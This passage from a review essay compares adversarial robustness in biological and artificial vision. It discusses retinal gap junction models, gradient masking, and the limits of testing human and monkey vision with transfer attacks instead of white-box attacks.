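The attack was probably not very strong, since an undefended network kept 11 per cent accuracy at the highest setting. Adversarial training also did well against the white-box attacks. Lu and colleagues base their claim to outperform it on results with random noise and other image damage, and on using 4.6 times less computation. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) likewise reports that infant-like changes in colour, sharpness and motion improve robustness to image corruptions, which is a different test from an attack.

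### Retinal gap junctions

The retina may filter out perturbations before the brain receives them. Gap junctions are electrical links through which current flows between neighbouring cells, evening out their signals. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled a sheet of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel, with voltages that follow

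$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + g\sum_j (V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

Here I_i is the current produced by light, g_L is the leak that pulls each cell back to its resting voltage E_L, c is the cell's capacitance, and g is the strength of the links to neighbouring cells j. If the voltages settle, a wave with a period of P pixels keeps a fraction

$$\frac{g_L}{g_L + 2g\,(1-\cos(2\pi/P))}$$

of the amplitude of an even change in brightness. With the study's leak of 1.4 nanosiemens and its stronger links of 5, a wave of period 4 keeps about 12 per cent and a wave of period 16 about 65 per cent. The sheet is therefore a kind of blur, applied equally across the image.

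On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet50 with this filter had 56.9 per cent accuracy under a single-step attack and 47.5 per cent under PGD. Training on noisy images raised these figures to 75.7 and 83.1 per cent. After that training, PGD did less damage than the single-step attack, which suggests gradient masking. Yue and colleagues confirmed this when they rewrote the filter as a network that let gradients through, which the original attacks had not used, and both attacks succeeded.

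They argue that biology may benefit from the same barrier, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker doesn't need that feedback, because anyone with an accurate model of the retina could use it to compute the gradient, and the retina would process the finished image as usual. Gap junctions may well reduce noise in the eye, but this experiment is not good evidence that they explain human robustness.

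### The missing white-box attack

Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system. Researchers have therefore tested people only with perturbations made on other systems or found by trial, while they routinely test networks with white-box attacks. Let r(x) be a system's response to an image and D the set of perturbations that an experiment tries, all within a budget ε. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in D}|r(x+\delta)-r(x)| \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|r(x+\delta)-r(x)|$$

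Experiments on people measure the left-hand side. Robustness to white-box attacks depends on the right-hand side, which could be much larger.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They fitted a network to the recordings, used it to design perturbations for each site, showed these to the monkey, and refitted the network to the new responses. Between the second and sixth days, perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1, less than the change from black to white in a single pixel, became 2.7 times as effective. The neurons hadn't changed, so an experimenter who stopped on the second day would have greatly overstated their robustness.

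By the end, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons weren't tested with full white-box attacks, as the networks were, so their true sensitivity may be higher. Unlike those networks, monkeys have a fovea, but the images spanned only 8°, too little for much peripheral blur. The comparison also covers only single sites, whereas an animal's judgement depends on many neurons, so a perturbation that changes one neuron's response may leave the judgement unchanged.

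The choice of source model matters for people too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations made on adversarially trained networks can strongly change which object people see, while those made on ordinary networks cannot. It describes its estimates as lower bounds. People therefore resist ordinary perturbations partly because these are transfer attacks from models poorly matched to human vision. Networks can also resist poorly matched transfer attacks without a fovea, as the adversarially trained ResNet50 did in Mukherjee and colleagues' transfer tests.

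Better models of human vision would make stronger attacks possible, but current robust networks are still imperfect models. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two agrees with whatever a person picks. A better test is how well 17 other robust networks, which had no part in making the images, matched people's choices. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

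Brain scans might supply better models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) attacked networks fitted to human scans, but notes that how such perturbations affect real brain responses is unknown.

Even a perfect model would not solve the problem Fort raised, that the original label is no longer a fair standard once a perturbation changes what people see. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' answers mistakes only because people with more time still saw the original object. They point out that if an attack targeted people who had no time limit, judging their answers would require another source of truth, such as knowledge of what was in front of the camera.
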